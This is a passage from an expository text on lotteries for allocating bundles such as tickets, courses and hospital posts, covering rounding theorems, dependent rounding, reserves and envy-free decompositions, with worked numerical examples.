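When all the tickets are identical, the theorem has a short proof, which also shows how to draw the lottery. Let group g have w_g members and a target probability p_g of winning. The constraints are that each p_g lies between 0 and 1 and that the sum of w_g p_g is at most k, the number of tickets. With m groups there are m unknowns, so at least m of these limits hold with equality at a corner of the feasible set. Only one of them can be the ticket limit, so at least m − 1 groups have probability 0 or 1, and at most one has a fractional probability.

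Suppose a corner gives a group of w people a fraction f strictly between 0 and 1. The ticket limit must then hold with equality, so the certain winners leave exactly fw tickets. This is a whole number between 1 and w − 1, so the group needs at most w − 1 extra tickets if it wins and leaves at most w − 1 unused if it loses. Letting it win with probability f reproduces the corner on average.

The target is a mixture of corners, so the designer draws a corner with its probability in the mixture. If that corner has a fractional group, the designer draws again to decide whether the group wins. No outcome uses more than k + s − 1 tickets. If the target uses all k tickets on average, so does every corner in the mixture, and no outcome uses fewer than k − s + 1.

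For the single person, two couples and three tickets, the target of 3/5 for everyone is a mixture of four corners, two of which contain half a couple. Tossing a fair coin for the half couple gives this lottery:

| Winners | Probability | Tickets used |
|---|---|---|
| Single person and first couple | 0.3 | 3 |
| Single person and second couple | 0.3 | 3 |
| Both couples | 0.2 | 4 |
| First couple only | 0.1 | 2 |
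| Second couple only | 0.1 | 2 |

Each group wins with probability 0.6, and the designer needs a fourth ticket with probability 0.2. Under any lottery with these winning probabilities, the designer needs it at least that often, because the couples' probabilities sum to 1.2.

A simpler lottery with the same chances draws each of the three pairs of groups with probability 0.3 and nobody with probability 0.1. Every group belongs to two of the pairs, so it wins with probability 0.6, and the average number of tickets used is 0.3 × (3 + 3 + 4) = 3. This lottery needs the fourth ticket with probability 0.3, and with probability 0.1 it leaves all three tickets unused. The theorem permits this because it limits only the excess.

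### Rounding when there are several kinds of object

Each kind of object adds a supply limit that can hold with equality at a corner, so when there are several kinds, many agents can have fractions at once. Suppose three workshops, a, b and c, have one place each. Student 1 wants a and b, student 2 wants b and c, and student 3 wants a and c, and none of them can use just one of the two. Giving each student a half chance of their pair respects supply on average and is a corner. But without extra places, only one student at a time can get their pair, as in the earlier case of three overlapping quotas.

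Nguyen and colleagues first prove a weaker claim, about single assignments instead of lotteries. Attach a number u_i(B), positive or negative, to every agent and bundle, and let the value of a table be the sum of u_i(B) x_i(B). The claim is that for any such numbers, and any table that respects supply on average, some near-feasible assignment has at least the same value as the table. The method for finding this assignment is *iterative rounding*:

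1. Among all tables that satisfy the current constraints, find a corner with the highest value.
2. Fix every entry that is 0 at 0 for good. Wherever an entry is 1, give the agent that bundle and subtract its contents from the supply.
3. If some entry was 1, return to step 1 with the agents and objects that remain.
4. If all the remaining entries are fractions, find an object whose remaining supply would fall short by at most s − 1 even if all of them became 1. Delete the supply constraint for that object and return to step 1.
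5. Stop when every entry is 0 or 1.

The value never falls from one step to the next, because fixing entries at their current values keeps the current table feasible, and deleting a constraint can only add feasible tables. The final assignment is therefore worth at least as much as the first corner, which is worth at least as much as the original table.

The excess stays within the margin because entries fixed at 0 stay at 0. After an object's constraint is deleted, later rounds can assign that object only through entries that were positive at the time of deletion, and Step 4 has already counted all of these as 1. An object whose constraint is never deleted has no excess. The method stops because every round fixes an entry or deletes a constraint, and there are finitely many of both.

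In the workshop example, let the value be the number of students who get what they want. The best corner gives each student a 1/2 chance of winning and has value 3/2. If all three students won, each workshop would have two participants for its one place. This excess of one equals s − 1, so step 4 can delete any of the three constraints. If it deletes the constraint for workshop a, the best table lets students 1 and 3 win and student 2 lose. The value is now 2, workshop a has one participant too many, and b and c are exactly full.

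The same method works for the single person and two couples. If the single person has a value of 1, the first couple 4 and the second couple 3, the best corner has the first couple winning, the second couple half winning and the single person losing. The method fixes the first couple's win and the single person's loss, which leaves one ticket for a couple who need two. It then deletes the ticket limit and lets the second couple win as well. Without the limit, the single person could also win, which would bring the total to five tickets, but the method has already fixed that person's loss.

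### Why step 4 never fails

It remains to show that some supply constraint is safe to delete whenever all the remaining entries are fractions. Like Dantzig's proof of the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the argument uses the fact that the number of positive entries at a corner is at most the number of independent constraints that hold with equality.

Suppose step 4 fails, and let c_j now denote the remaining supply of object j. For every object j that still has a constraint, setting all the remaining entries to 1 would use more than c_j + s − 1 copies, and therefore at least c_j + s, since both quantities are whole numbers.

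Give each positive entry one token, and let it divide the token among the constraints as follows:

- The equation for agent i receives x_i(B).
- The constraint for each object j in the bundle receives B_j (1 − x_i(B))/s.

The shares taken from each entry total at most the amount available in it, because the objects' shares add up to (1 − x_i(B)) times the size of the bundle divided by s, and the size is at most s.

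The equation for an agent collects the sum of that agent's entries, which is 1. Now take an object j whose constraint holds with equality. The entries that contain it would use at least c_j + s copies if they were all 1, and they use exactly c_j at their current values. The constraint therefore collects at least

(1/s) × ((c_j + s) − c_j) = 1 token.

Every constraint that holds with equality thus has at least one token, so there are at least as many positive entries as independent constraints of this kind. A corner cannot have more positive entries than such constraints, so the two numbers are equal.

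It remains to rule out equality. If the numbers are equal, each independent constraint receives exactly one token and nothing is left over. Every remaining bundle must then have exactly s items, because an entry for a smaller bundle would leave part of its token unused. The independent constraints must also include the equations for all the remaining agents and the constraints for all the objects in their bundles, since otherwise some tokens would go to constraints outside this set.

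In the sum of the supply equations for these objects, each entry appears once for every item in its bundle, so its total coefficient is s. In the sum of the agents' equations, each entry has coefficient 1. The first sum is therefore s times the second, so the constraints were not independent. This contradiction shows that step 4 always finds a constraint to delete.

Counting tokens also identifies a constraint that can be dropped. In the workshop example, students 1 and 3 each have a probability of 1/2 of receiving a bundle that contains a, so each contributes (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4 of a token to workshop a's constraint. That constraint receives only half a token in total, and step 4 could fail only if every constraint received at least one.

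### From good roundings to a lottery

Iterative rounding gives one assignment for each choice of the values u_i(B), but this alone does not control anyone's probabilities. Because it works for every choice of values, we can use a geometric argument to derive a theorem about lotteries from it.

Each near-feasible assignment is a point in a space with one coordinate for each pair of an agent and a bundle. There are finitely many such points, so their *convex hull*, the set of averages of all lotteries over them, has flat sides. By the theorem, every table that respects supply on average lies in this convex hull.

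If some table x lay outside the body, a flat surface called a separating hyperplane would run between them. Its coefficients would give values u_i(B) for which x is worth strictly more than every near-feasible assignment. But by the rounding result, some near-feasible assignment is worth at least as much as x for these same values. This is a contradiction, so x lies in the body and is the average of a lottery. The rounding result has to cover negative values because the coefficients of a hyperplane can have either sign.

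In the workshop example, one such lottery has six equally likely outcomes, one for each student winning alone and one for each pair of students winning together. Each student wins in three of the six, so each has a one-half chance. Any two students have only one workshop in common, so no outcome needs more than one extra place.

The separation argument shows that a lottery exists but does not construct it. Nguyen and colleagues describe two algorithms that can find one in a reasonable time, although the more practical one reproduces the target only approximately, within any error the designer chooses.

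### Where the rounding argument comes from

Nguyen and colleagues describe their rounding result as a slight extension of one in combinatorial optimization, from Király, Lau and Singh's *Degree Bounded Matroids and Submodular Flows* (2012). That paper studies *matroids*, structures that generalise linear independence and whose largest independent sets are called bases. The problem is to find a lowest-cost basis that contains at most a given number of elements from each of several sets. Deciding whether any basis meets all the limits is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. But if each element belongs to at most Δ of the sets, Király and colleagues can quickly find a basis that exceeds no limit by more than Δ − 1 and costs no more than the lowest-cost basis that meets them all. They adapted the counting argument for this bound from work by Bansal and colleagues on spanning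 trees.

To translate this to bundles, let the elements be agent–bundle pairs. A basis then consists of one bundle for each agent, and each object's listed set contains the pairs whose bundle includes that object. A pair belongs to as many of these sets as its bundle has different objects, so Δ corresponds to s. Because an element either belongs to a set or does not, this translation cannot account for two copies of the same object in a bundle. The version for bundles counts copies, which is necessary when a couple want two identical tickets.

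Király and colleagues also consider lower limits, which matter to a designer who wants to avoid nearly empty courses or an outcome in which nobody wins a ticket. With lower limits alone, the shortfall is again at most Δ − 1. With both kinds of limit, they guarantee only that no limit is missed by more than 2Δ − 1, and they construct an example with twelve elements in which their method gets stuck if the smaller margin is required. For lotteries over bundles, Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi state that a symmetric lower limit doubles the error on both sides, to 2(s − 1). The short proof for identical tickets gives a tighter bound, keeping every outcome within s − 1 of the supply in both directions.

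### Soft capacities and reserves

The theorem can be used as it stands where the designer can find a few extra places after the draw. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of university courses. If students take at most five courses a term, no course goes more than four students over its limit, and a classroom with 20 seats can usually fit four more chairs. Teaching hospitals may have similar room for adjustment. When couples look for hospital posts together, there may be no stable matching, meaning one where no student and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Nguyen and Vohra (2018), in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Couples*, prove that changing each hospital's capacity by at most two posts is always enough to make a stable matching possible. The total number of posts never falls and rises by at most four.

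A limit on the total over many draws is also easier to meet than a limit on each draw. The lottery respects supply on average, so an organiser who runs it weekly and can carry tickets over between weeks will need hardly any extra tickets in the long run. None of this helps when each draw has a fixed number of seats or the law caps the number of visas.

When supply limits are hard, Nguyen and colleagues suggest reserving s − 1 units of each object. The designer chooses a table that respects the reduced supply on average and applies the theorem to it. The outcomes may exceed the reduced supply by at most s − 1 units, so they never exceed the true supply.

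With identical tickets, this means planning for k − s + 1 tickets instead of k. Arnosti and Bonet use the theorem in this way to give each of the n people a chance of (k − s + 1)/n. For the single person and two couples with three tickets, one ticket goes into reserve and everyone's chance falls from 3/5 to 2/5. The following lottery produces these chances:

| Winners | Probability | Tickets used |
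|---|---|---|
| First couple only | 0.3 | 2 |
| Second couple only | 0.3 | 2 |
| Single person only | 0.2 | 1 |
| Single person and first couple | 0.1 | 3 |
| Single person and second couple | 0.1 | 3 |

This lottery uses two of the three tickets on average. A reserve leaves an average share κ = (s − 1)/k of the tickets unused, which is a third here but much smaller in most real lotteries. The group draw for the Big Sur Marathon, with 702 places and groups of up to 15, would have to hold back 14 places, or 2 per cent.

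A full reserve is always sufficient but may be larger than necessary. In the small example, the designer could toss one coin to choose a couple and another to decide whether the single person also wins. Everyone then has a chance of 1/2, and no outcome uses more than three tickets. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi recommend lowering the capacities gradually and checking each time whether any outcome of the resulting lottery still exceeds the true limits. By the theorem, the designer never has to lower them by more than s − 1.

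Reserves are least useful when there are many kinds of object with few copies of each, because the designer has to hold back s − 1 copies of every kind. The two students' rooms are an extreme case. A bundle is a room for each of four years, so s = 4, but each room has only one place in each year. The designer therefore can't hold back three places, and a guarantee of at most four occupants is worthless with only two students.

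For such problems, Echenique and colleagues choose directly among lotteries over feasible assignments, so no outcome exceeds supply. They prove that if a feasible assignment exists, one of these lotteries leaves no agent preferring another's chances and is also *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other feasible lottery would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The designer can no longer fix each agent's probabilities first, and has to know how strongly agents prefer one bundle to another. There can also be far more feasible assignments than entries in a table of agents and bundles.

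## Finding a lottery and choosing among the many that fit

Given any values for the agents' bundles, iterative rounding returns a near-feasible assignment worth at least as much as the target table. To get a lottery from this procedure, the designer has to choose values so that some mixture of the returned assignments equals the target. For identical tickets, a much simpler method draws an outcome directly in a few random steps. Either way, the result is one of many lotteries with the same probabilities, and the participants may care which one the designer uses.

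### From single assignments to a lottery

Nguyen and colleagues note that the ellipsoid method, a standard tool of convex optimization, gives an exact lottery in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The method searches for a value for every agent–bundle pair and a number t such that the target is worth more than t but every near-feasible assignment is worth at most t, although no such values and t exist.

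This search has few unknowns but a constraint for every near-feasible assignment, and there are far too many of those to list. The ellipsoid method avoids listing them by enclosing all the candidates in an ellipsoid and testing the one at the centre. If this candidate violates a constraint, the method keeps the half of the ellipsoid that could still satisfy the constraint, encloses that half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. If the candidate makes the target worth more than t, the rounding procedure finds a violated constraint, because it returns an assignment worth at least as much as the target and therefore more than t.

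Eventually the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. The assignments found so far then rule out every candidate, so no flat surface separates the target from them. The target is therefore a mixture of these assignments, and a linear program of manageable size finds the weights.

The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, so Nguyen and colleagues also give an algorithm that keeps a short list of assignments and improves it. Each assignment is a point in a space of d dimensions, one for each agent–bundle pair, and the target x is another point in this space. The designer chooses an acceptable error ε, puts any near-feasible assignment on the list, and proceeds as follows:

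1. Find the mixture y of the listed assignments that is closest to x. If its distance from x is less than ε, stop and use this mixture as the lottery.
2. Otherwise, keep only the assignments needed to form y. At most d are necessary, because y lies on the surface of the set of mixtures.
3. Draw a line from y to x and continue past x for a short distance δ, to a point z.
4. Give each agent–bundle pair the corresponding coordinate of x − y as its value, and use the rounding procedure to find a near-feasible assignment worth at least as much as z.
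5. Add this assignment to the list and return to step 1.

The new assignment lies at least as far in the direction of x as z does. The segment from y to the new assignment therefore starts out towards x, so some point on it is closer to x than y was. Let t now be the point where the segment crosses the plane through z perpendicular to the line from y to x. The points y, z and t form a right triangle in which the side from y to z is longer than δ and the side from z to t is at most D, the largest distance between two near-feasible assignments. By similar triangles, the new distance to x is at most D/√(D² + δ²) times the old one.

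Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most 1 − γ, so the algorithm stops after at most ln(D/ε)/γ rounds. If δ is a tenth of D, for example, each further decimal place of accuracy takes at most 463 rounds. The final list has at most d + 1 assignments, all near-feasible, so the error affects the agents' chances but not the capacities.

This bound assumes that all tables within δ of the target x also respect supply on average. A target that uses up the whole supply does not meet this condition, so the designer has to move it slightly inwards first.

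The single person and two couples make a small example. With one of the three tickets in reserve, everyone's target is again 2/5. It is enough to record each group's chance of winning, so the target is the point (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). Suppose the list starts with the outcome in which nobody wins, at a distance of 0.69. All three groups then have the same value, and the rounding procedure returns the single person together with one of the couples, say couple A. Mixing this outcome with "nobody" gives the single person and couple A their 0.4 and leaves couple B with nothing, at a distance of 0.4. Now only couple B has a positive value, and the procedure returns couple B alone. The closest mixture of the three outcomes is the target itself:

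- the single person and couple A win with probability 0.4;
- couple B wins alone with probability 0.4;
- nobody wins with probability 0.2.

The target has no room around it here, so the bound on the number of rounds does not apply, but two rounds are enough.

Pham and colleagues also build their lottery over airport schedules greedily, one schedule at a time. But they don't let any schedule exceed capacity, so an error can remain no matter how long the procedure runs.

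### Shifting chances between two groups

If there is only one kind of ticket, the designer can use *dependent rounding*, which requires no lists or geometry and adjusts the groups' chances two at a time. Let group g have w_g members and a chance p_g of winning, and call a group undecided while its chance is strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Choose any two undecided groups, g and h.
2. Work out how far p_g can rise if p_h falls by w_g/w_h times as much, until p_g reaches 1 or p_h reaches 0. Call this rise α.
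3. Work out how far p_g can fall if p_h rises by w_g/w_h times as much, until p_g reaches 0 or p_h reaches 1. Call this fall β.
4. Raise p_g by α with probability β/(α + β), or lower it by β with probability α/(α + β), and adjust p_h to match.
5. Repeat until at most one group is undecided. If one remains, with chance f, let it win with probability f.

On average, step 4 changes p_g by (αβ − βα)/(α + β) = 0. The change in p_h is a fixed multiple of the change in p_g, so it also averages zero, and every group wins with exactly its target probability. Each draw leaves the expected number of tickets unchanged, whatever its outcome, because when group g gains w_g α tickets, group h loses w_h × (w_g/w_h) α = w_g α. Each draw settles at least one group, so m groups need at most m draws.

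Only the last draw can move the total away from its target T, the sum of w_g p_g over all groups. By then at most one group has a fractional chance, as at a corner in the short proof for identical tickets, so the same bound holds and the total is always within s − 1 of T if T is a whole number. That proof first writes the target as a mixture of corners, while dependent rounding reaches a corner by random steps.

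In the running example, suppose the designer begins with the single person and couple A. The single person's chance can rise by 0.6, which lowers the couple's by 0.3, or fall by 0.4, which raises the couple's by 0.2. The rise therefore has probability 0.4. Couples A and B come next:

| After the first draw | Probability | After the second draw | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 1, A 0.1, B 0.4 | 0.4 | Single 1, A 0.5, B 0 | 0.08 |
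| | | Single 1, A 0, B 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Single 0, A 0.6, B 0.4 | 0.6 | Single 0, A 1, B 0 | 0.36 |
| | | Single 0, A 0, B 1 | 0.24 |

If half a couple is left, a fair coin decides whether it wins. The complete lottery is:

| Winners | Probability | Tickets used |
|---|---|---|
| Single person only | 0.20 | 1 |
| Single person and couple A | 0.04 | 3 |
| Single person and couple B | 0.16 | 3 |
| Couple A only | 0.36 | 2 |
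| Couple B only | 0.24 | 2 |

The single person wins with probability 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.4, couple A with 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, and couple B with 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. The target is two tickets, and the lottery always uses between one and three.

The step has several origins. The pivotal method, which Deville and Tillé published in 1998 for survey sampling, uses it to draw a sample of fixed size, as *Protected Unbiased Sparsification* (2026) points out. If the units come up in a fixed order, the method is equivalent to a form of systematic sampling, according to *On a characterization of ordered pivotal sampling* (2012). Srinivasan (2001), in *Distributions on level-sets with applications to approximation algorithms*, used the step to choose a fixed number of items with given probabilities, in time proportional to the number of items. Gandhi, Khuller and colleagues (2006), in *Dependent rounding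 and its applications to approximation algorithms*, extended it to tables, where it resembles the loops that Budish and colleagues use for nested quotas.

These versions count every item once. In participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which public projects to fund from a fixed budget, items have unequal weights because projects differ in cost. Projects correspond to groups, and their costs to group sizes. In *Fair Lotteries for Participatory Budgeting*, Aziz, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove that in every outcome, adding or removing some single project is enough to reach or cross the budget line. For tickets, this means that whenever the winners need more than the supply, dropping one group brings the total within it.

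But the designer cannot always choose which group to drop. In a version of an example from Aziz and colleagues, five tickets are available for a single person, who should always win, and two parties of three, which should each win with probability 2/3. The parties' chances sum to 4/3, so both must win in the same draw at least a third of the time. With the single person, they then need seven tickets, and dropping the single person still leaves six. Aziz and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee a total that removing *any* one winner would bring within budget.

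A designer might prefer never to exceed the target total, T. *Cost Preserving Dependent Rounding for Allocation Problems* (2025) studies rounding of this kind. This requirement is demanding because if the average total is T and no outcome exceeds T, every outcome must equal T. Where that is impossible, the chances have to change, as they do when the designer sets tickets aside.

Dependent rounding also has difficulty controlling several totals at once. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) studies citizens' panels, which need a fixed number of members and roughly the right numbers of women, young people and other groups. Ordinary dependent rounding gives each volunteer the right chance of selection and the panel the right size, but it does not control how many members come from each group. The paper uses a form of iterative rounding that keeps both properties.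 The number of members chosen from each category then differs from its expected value by at most the number of characteristics the organisers track.

### Who wins together, and how many tickets stay unused

The outcome of dependent rounding depends on which groups meet first. If the designer starts with the two couples instead, one of them reaches a chance of 0.8 and the other drops out. Continuing from there gives the lottery that illustrated reserves in the discussion of soft capacities. Together with the result of the nearest-point algorithm, this makes three lotteries in which everyone has a 2/5 chance:

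| Winners | Couples first | Single person and couple A first | Nearest-point algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single person only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Single person and couple A | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Single person and couple B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Couple A only | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Couple B only | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

If the single person is a friend of couple A, the friends go together 10, 4 or 40 per cent of the time, depending on the lottery. To avoid favouring either couple, the designer can choose the first pair at random. In this example, drawing each of the three possible pairs with equal probability gives the same lottery as starting with the couples.

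All three lotteries leave one ticket unused on average, as would any lottery with the same chances, because the average number of tickets used is the sum of w_g p_g. The lotteries differ in how much the number used varies. The nearest-point lottery leaves all three tickets unused with probability 0.2, while both forms of dependent rounding always use at least one ticket and use exactly two with probability 0.6. No lottery with these chances can use exactly two more often, because the total is odd whenever the single person wins, which happens with probability 0.4.

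Dependent rounding keeps totals steady because it makes the groups' successes *negatively correlated*. Each draw lowers the expected product of the two groups' chances by (w_g/w_h)αβ, so two groups win together no more often than they would in independent draws. In this example, the single person and either couple would win together with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in independent draws. Under dependent rounding, the probability is 0.04 for the single person and couple A, and 0.16 for the single person and couple B. In the nearest-point lottery, it is 0.40 for the single person and couple A. *Dependent randomized rounding for clustering and partition systems with knapsack constraints* (2017) states the property for sets of any size and notes that it can fail when there is more than one weighted limit.

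In a large draw, negative correlation makes the number of winners from any one group, such as a town, unlikely to be far from its average, even if the designer set no quota for that group.

Many lotteries can provide equal chances and a nearly fixed total. Gölz, Peters and Procaccia (2022) give the US House of Representatives as an example in *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins*. New York's 2020 population entitled it to 26.56 seats, and a lottery could give it 27 seats with probability 0.56 and 26 otherwise. A vast number of lotteries round every state's entitlement in this way, so they argue that a designer needs further criteria. Their criterion is that no state should lose a seat because the House has grown.

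### Envy after the draw

When objects differ, decompositions can also be compared by how often one person prefers what another received. Kawase, Suksompong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decomposition Envy-Freeness in Random Assignment* that research on random assignment has mostly ignored the choice of decomposition, and that a bad choice can undo the fairness of a table.

Suppose three people all rank three objects a, b, c, and each has a 1/3 chance of each object. Here are two lotteries with these chances:

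| Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Cyclic lottery | Uniform lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| b | c | a | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| c | a | b | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| a | c | b | 0 | 1/6 |
| b | a | c | 0 | 1/6 |
| c | b | a | 0 | 1/6 |

Under the cyclic lottery, person 2 envies person 1 in the first two outcomes, which have total probability 2/3. Under the uniform lottery, the probability is 1/2 for every pair. With n people, the cyclic lottery gives person 2 a probability of (n − 1)/n of envying person 1, which is close to 1 in a large group. If the draw takes place every week, person 2 will notice how often person 1 does better. Birkhoff's algorithm produces this kind of lottery. With three people, its first step removes a permutation with weight 1/3, after which only two other permutations are possible.

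Kawase and colleagues call a lottery *decomposition envy-free* if no person envies any other with probability above 1/2. No lottery could meet a lower limit when two people have the same ranking, because one of them always envies the other. When groups have equal chances of identical tickets, every lottery meets the condition. One group envies another only if it loses and the other wins. If each wins with probability p, the probability of this is at most the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is never above 1/2.

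Random priority also passes this test because, in half of all orders, a given person chooses before a given rival and so does not envy what the rival takes later. The same argument applies to any lottery over orders that makes each order as likely as its reverse.

The criterion is weak on its own. Suppose person 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, person 2 ranks them b, c, a, and person 3 ranks them c, a, b. A coin flip between giving everyone their first choice and giving everyone their last choice satisfies the criterion, although nobody needs to receive their last choice. The criterion is more useful when the table must also be *envy-free*. This means that, for any given object, each person's own row gives them at least as high a chance of getting that object or one they rank higher as anyone else's row would. Probabilistic serial always produces envy-free tables.

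Kawase and colleagues prove that every envy-free table for at most three people has a decomposition that is also envy-free. For three people, the construction gives all six assignments equal weight, just enough to subtract the table's smallest entry from all nine cells. The remainder contains a zero and has only one decomposition.

They also prove it for any number of people with at most two different rankings. In this case, the lottery takes an assignment that the table allows and rearranges the objects evenly among people with the same ranking, then does the same with what is left of the table. In their example, three people rank four objects a, b, c, d and a fourth ranks them b, c, d, a. Probabilistic serial gives these chances:

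| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The resulting lottery amounts to drawing person 4's object with the probabilities in the bottom row, then distributing the other three objects at random. Person 1 envies person 4 with probability 5/12, and person 4 envies person 1 with probability 1/4.

For tables from probabilistic serial with at least three people, Kawase and colleagues can always keep the probability of envy to at most (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is far above 1/2 when n is large. They also rule out an obvious way to improve this bound, which is to extend the argument for random priority to all such tables. That argument needs a lottery over orders in which each order is as likely as its reverse, and they give a table for four people that no such lottery produces, although it has an envy-free decomposition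 of another kind.

### Four people and beyond

Li, He and Li (2026) settled the case of four people five months later in *Envy-Free Decompositions of Random Assignments*. They first observe that, in any outcome, the number of people someone envies equals the number of objects they would prefer to their own, because each of those objects belongs to somebody. The sum of a person's probabilities of envying each of the others is therefore the same in every decomposition of a table. For example, person 2 envies person 1 with probability 2/3 and person 3 with probability 1/3 in the cyclic lottery, and envies each with probability 1/2 in the uniform lottery, so the sum is 1 in both.

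If the table is envy-free, this sum is at most (n − 1)/2, an average of at most 1/2 for each of the other n − 1 people. A decomposition can therefore fail only by concentrating envy on particular people.

For a given set of rankings, the envy-free tables form a polytope, and every table in it is a mixture of the corners. A mixture of tables can use the corresponding mixture of their lotteries, so if every corner has an envy-free decomposition, every table does. Li and colleagues used a computer to enumerate the corners for four people, and found 26,927 across the 762 essentially different sets of rankings. Their program found a lottery for each corner in exact fractions, and a separate 40-line program checked the lotteries. The computation took less than half a minute.

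The same approach shows that the answer is yes for five people with at most four different rankings. This computation took about a day and involved more than 200 million corners. The answer is also yes for six people in three pairs, with each pair sharing a ranking, and for all tables that probabilistic serial produces for five people. A search for counterexamples with up to seven people found none. Li and colleagues conjecture that every envy-free table has an envy-free decomposition. The smallest open case has five people with five different rankings.

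The conjecture has been proved for any number of people when the table has at most two different rows, or when all but two people have the same ranking. In the second case, a suitable lottery is the one with *maximum entropy*, which spreads probability as evenly as the table permits.

None of the standard ways to decompose a table works in general. In one family of nearly uniform tables, the greedy version of Birkhoff's algorithm, which always removes the permutation with the largest possible weight, returns a cyclic lottery whose probability of envy comes arbitrarily close to (n − 1)/n. Other decompositions of the same tables keep it close to 1/2. For one table with four people, the maximum-entropy lottery has an envy probability of 25/48, while another lottery achieves 7/16. Dependent rounding reached 0.52 in an experiment with five people. Its negative correlation applies to entries in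 the same row or column, but envy depends on what two different people receive, which involves entries in different rows and columns.

For a small table, a designer can find the lottery with the least envy by linear programming, with one unknown for each of the n! assignments, but this is impractical for large n. If the table need not be envy-free, even deciding whether it has an envy-free decomposition is NP-complete. Li and colleagues prove this by translating the problem of colouring a network's points with three colours so that no two linked points match. Each point becomes a person who receives one of three "colour" objects, each with probability 1/3. The rankings are chosen so that, for two linked points, the probabilities that each person envies the other sum to 1 plus the probability that their colours match. Both can therefore be at most 1/2 only if the colours never match.

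### The shortest list

Before a public draw, an organiser may want to publish every possible outcome with its probability, and a short list is easier to check. Finding the shortest list means decomposing a doubly stochastic matrix into the fewest permutations, which Dufossé and Uçar proved to be NP-hard in 2016. According to *Birkhoff's Decomposition Revisited* (2020), the problem remains intractable even when four permutations are enough. The *Quantum Optimization Benchmarking Library* (2025) includes it among its ten test cases for new kinds of computer.

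That paper is about switches in data networks, where each permutation is a way of connecting inputs to outputs and every change of connections takes time. So an approximate decomposition with few permutations is often good enough. Birkhoff's algorithm is poor at finding one, because the permutations it has found typically remain far from the target table until the last round. Other methods reduce the error exponentially as the number of permutations grows.

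Keeping a lottery's list of assignments short can conflict with fairness. In the example with three people who rank three objects identically, every lottery that gives each person an equal chance of each object puts some weight w on each of the three cyclic assignments and 1/3 − w on each of the other three. Person 2 then envies person 1 with probability 1/3 + w, and person 1 envies person 2 with probability 2/3 − w. Envy-freeness requires both probabilities to be at most 1/2, which happens only if w = 1/6. An envy-free lottery therefore needs all six assignments, twice as many as the shortest list.

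Li and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a table can be decomposed into only Pareto efficient assignments. Random priority guarantees Pareto efficient assignments, but a designer who starts from an arbitrary table may not be able to tell whether such a decomposition exists.

When tickets are identical, it is always possible to find a lottery with a moderately short list of outcomes. There is one dimension for each of the m groups, so the nearest-point algorithm needs at most m + 1 outcomes. Dependent rounding may have exponentially many possible outcomes, but it doesn't have to list them. Aziz and colleagues return only the outcome drawn. An organiser who uses dependent rounding can publish the groups' chances and the rules for each step in advance, then make the random draws in public.

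## Courses, hospitals and other places of several kinds

Students care which courses they can combine, and a couple applying for hospital posts cares how far apart the two hospitals are. By the Nguyen–Peivandi–Vohra theorem, a designer can fix each agent's chances of receiving each bundle and then find a lottery that exceeds no supply by more than s − 1, where s is the size of the largest bundle. If students take up to five courses, for example, each course needs at most four extra seats. The designer must still choose the chances without using money, based on preferences that only the agents know. Nguyen and colleagues propose three rules for this. Each rule produces a table of chances over bundles, and the theorem is then used to find the lottery, so the margin is the same for all three.

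### Maximising welfare without envy

In the first rule, every agent i reports a value u_i(B) for each bundle B, and the designer gives each agent a positive weight w_i. A linear program then finds the chances x_i(B) that maximise

Σ_i Σ_B w_i u_i(B) x_i(B).

Each agent's chances must sum to one, the table must respect supply on average, and it must satisfy

Σ_B u_i(B) x_i(B) ≥ Σ_B u_i(B) x_j(B) for all agents i and j.

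The last condition means that no agent, judging by their own values, prefers another agent's lottery. Without it, agents could gain by exaggerating their values. Suppose two students want the same pair of workshops, with one place in each, and value the pair at 10 and 9. The program would give the pair to the first student for certain, but the second could get it instead by claiming a value of 100. The condition requires the two students to have equal chances, so each gets the pair with probability 1/2 whatever values they report.

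Before the draw, the table has the highest weighted welfare of all envy-free tables. After the draw, one student may well envy another.

In a small market, an agent can still shift the solution by misreporting. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the possible gain vanishes in large markets if there are finitely many types of agent, agents of the same type have the same weight, and the program has a unique solution. Under these conditions, for any ε > 0 there is a number n₀ such that no agent can gain more than ε in expected utility by lying when at least n₀ agents report each type.

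To see why, suppose an agent of type p claims to be of type q. One fewer agent then reports p, and one more reports q. If many agents report each type, the program hardly changes, and because its solution is unique, the solution hardly changes either. The agent therefore receives almost the same lottery that type q would have received anyway, and by the envy-free condition that lottery is no better for the agent than the one for type p. If there were several solutions, a single report could change which one the program selects. A small change in the weights is enough to remove such ties.

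A practical drawback is that the rule needs a number for every bundle. With 20 courses, there are already 15,504 ways to choose five.

### A market with equal budgets

The second rule extends a market that Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed in 1979 for people who each want one object. Everyone receives the same budget of artificial money and spends it on chances of getting objects. In the version for bundles, each object has a price, a bundle costs the sum of its objects' prices, and each agent buys the best lottery over bundles that they can afford. Agents can buy fractions of bundles at this stage, so standard results on competitive markets guarantee that there are prices at which supply and demand balance.

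The resulting table is efficient, and it is envy-free because everyone could have afforded everyone else's lottery. Nguyen and colleagues show that the linear program with suitable weights gives the same table, and they state that here too, participants no longer gain by misreporting in large markets.

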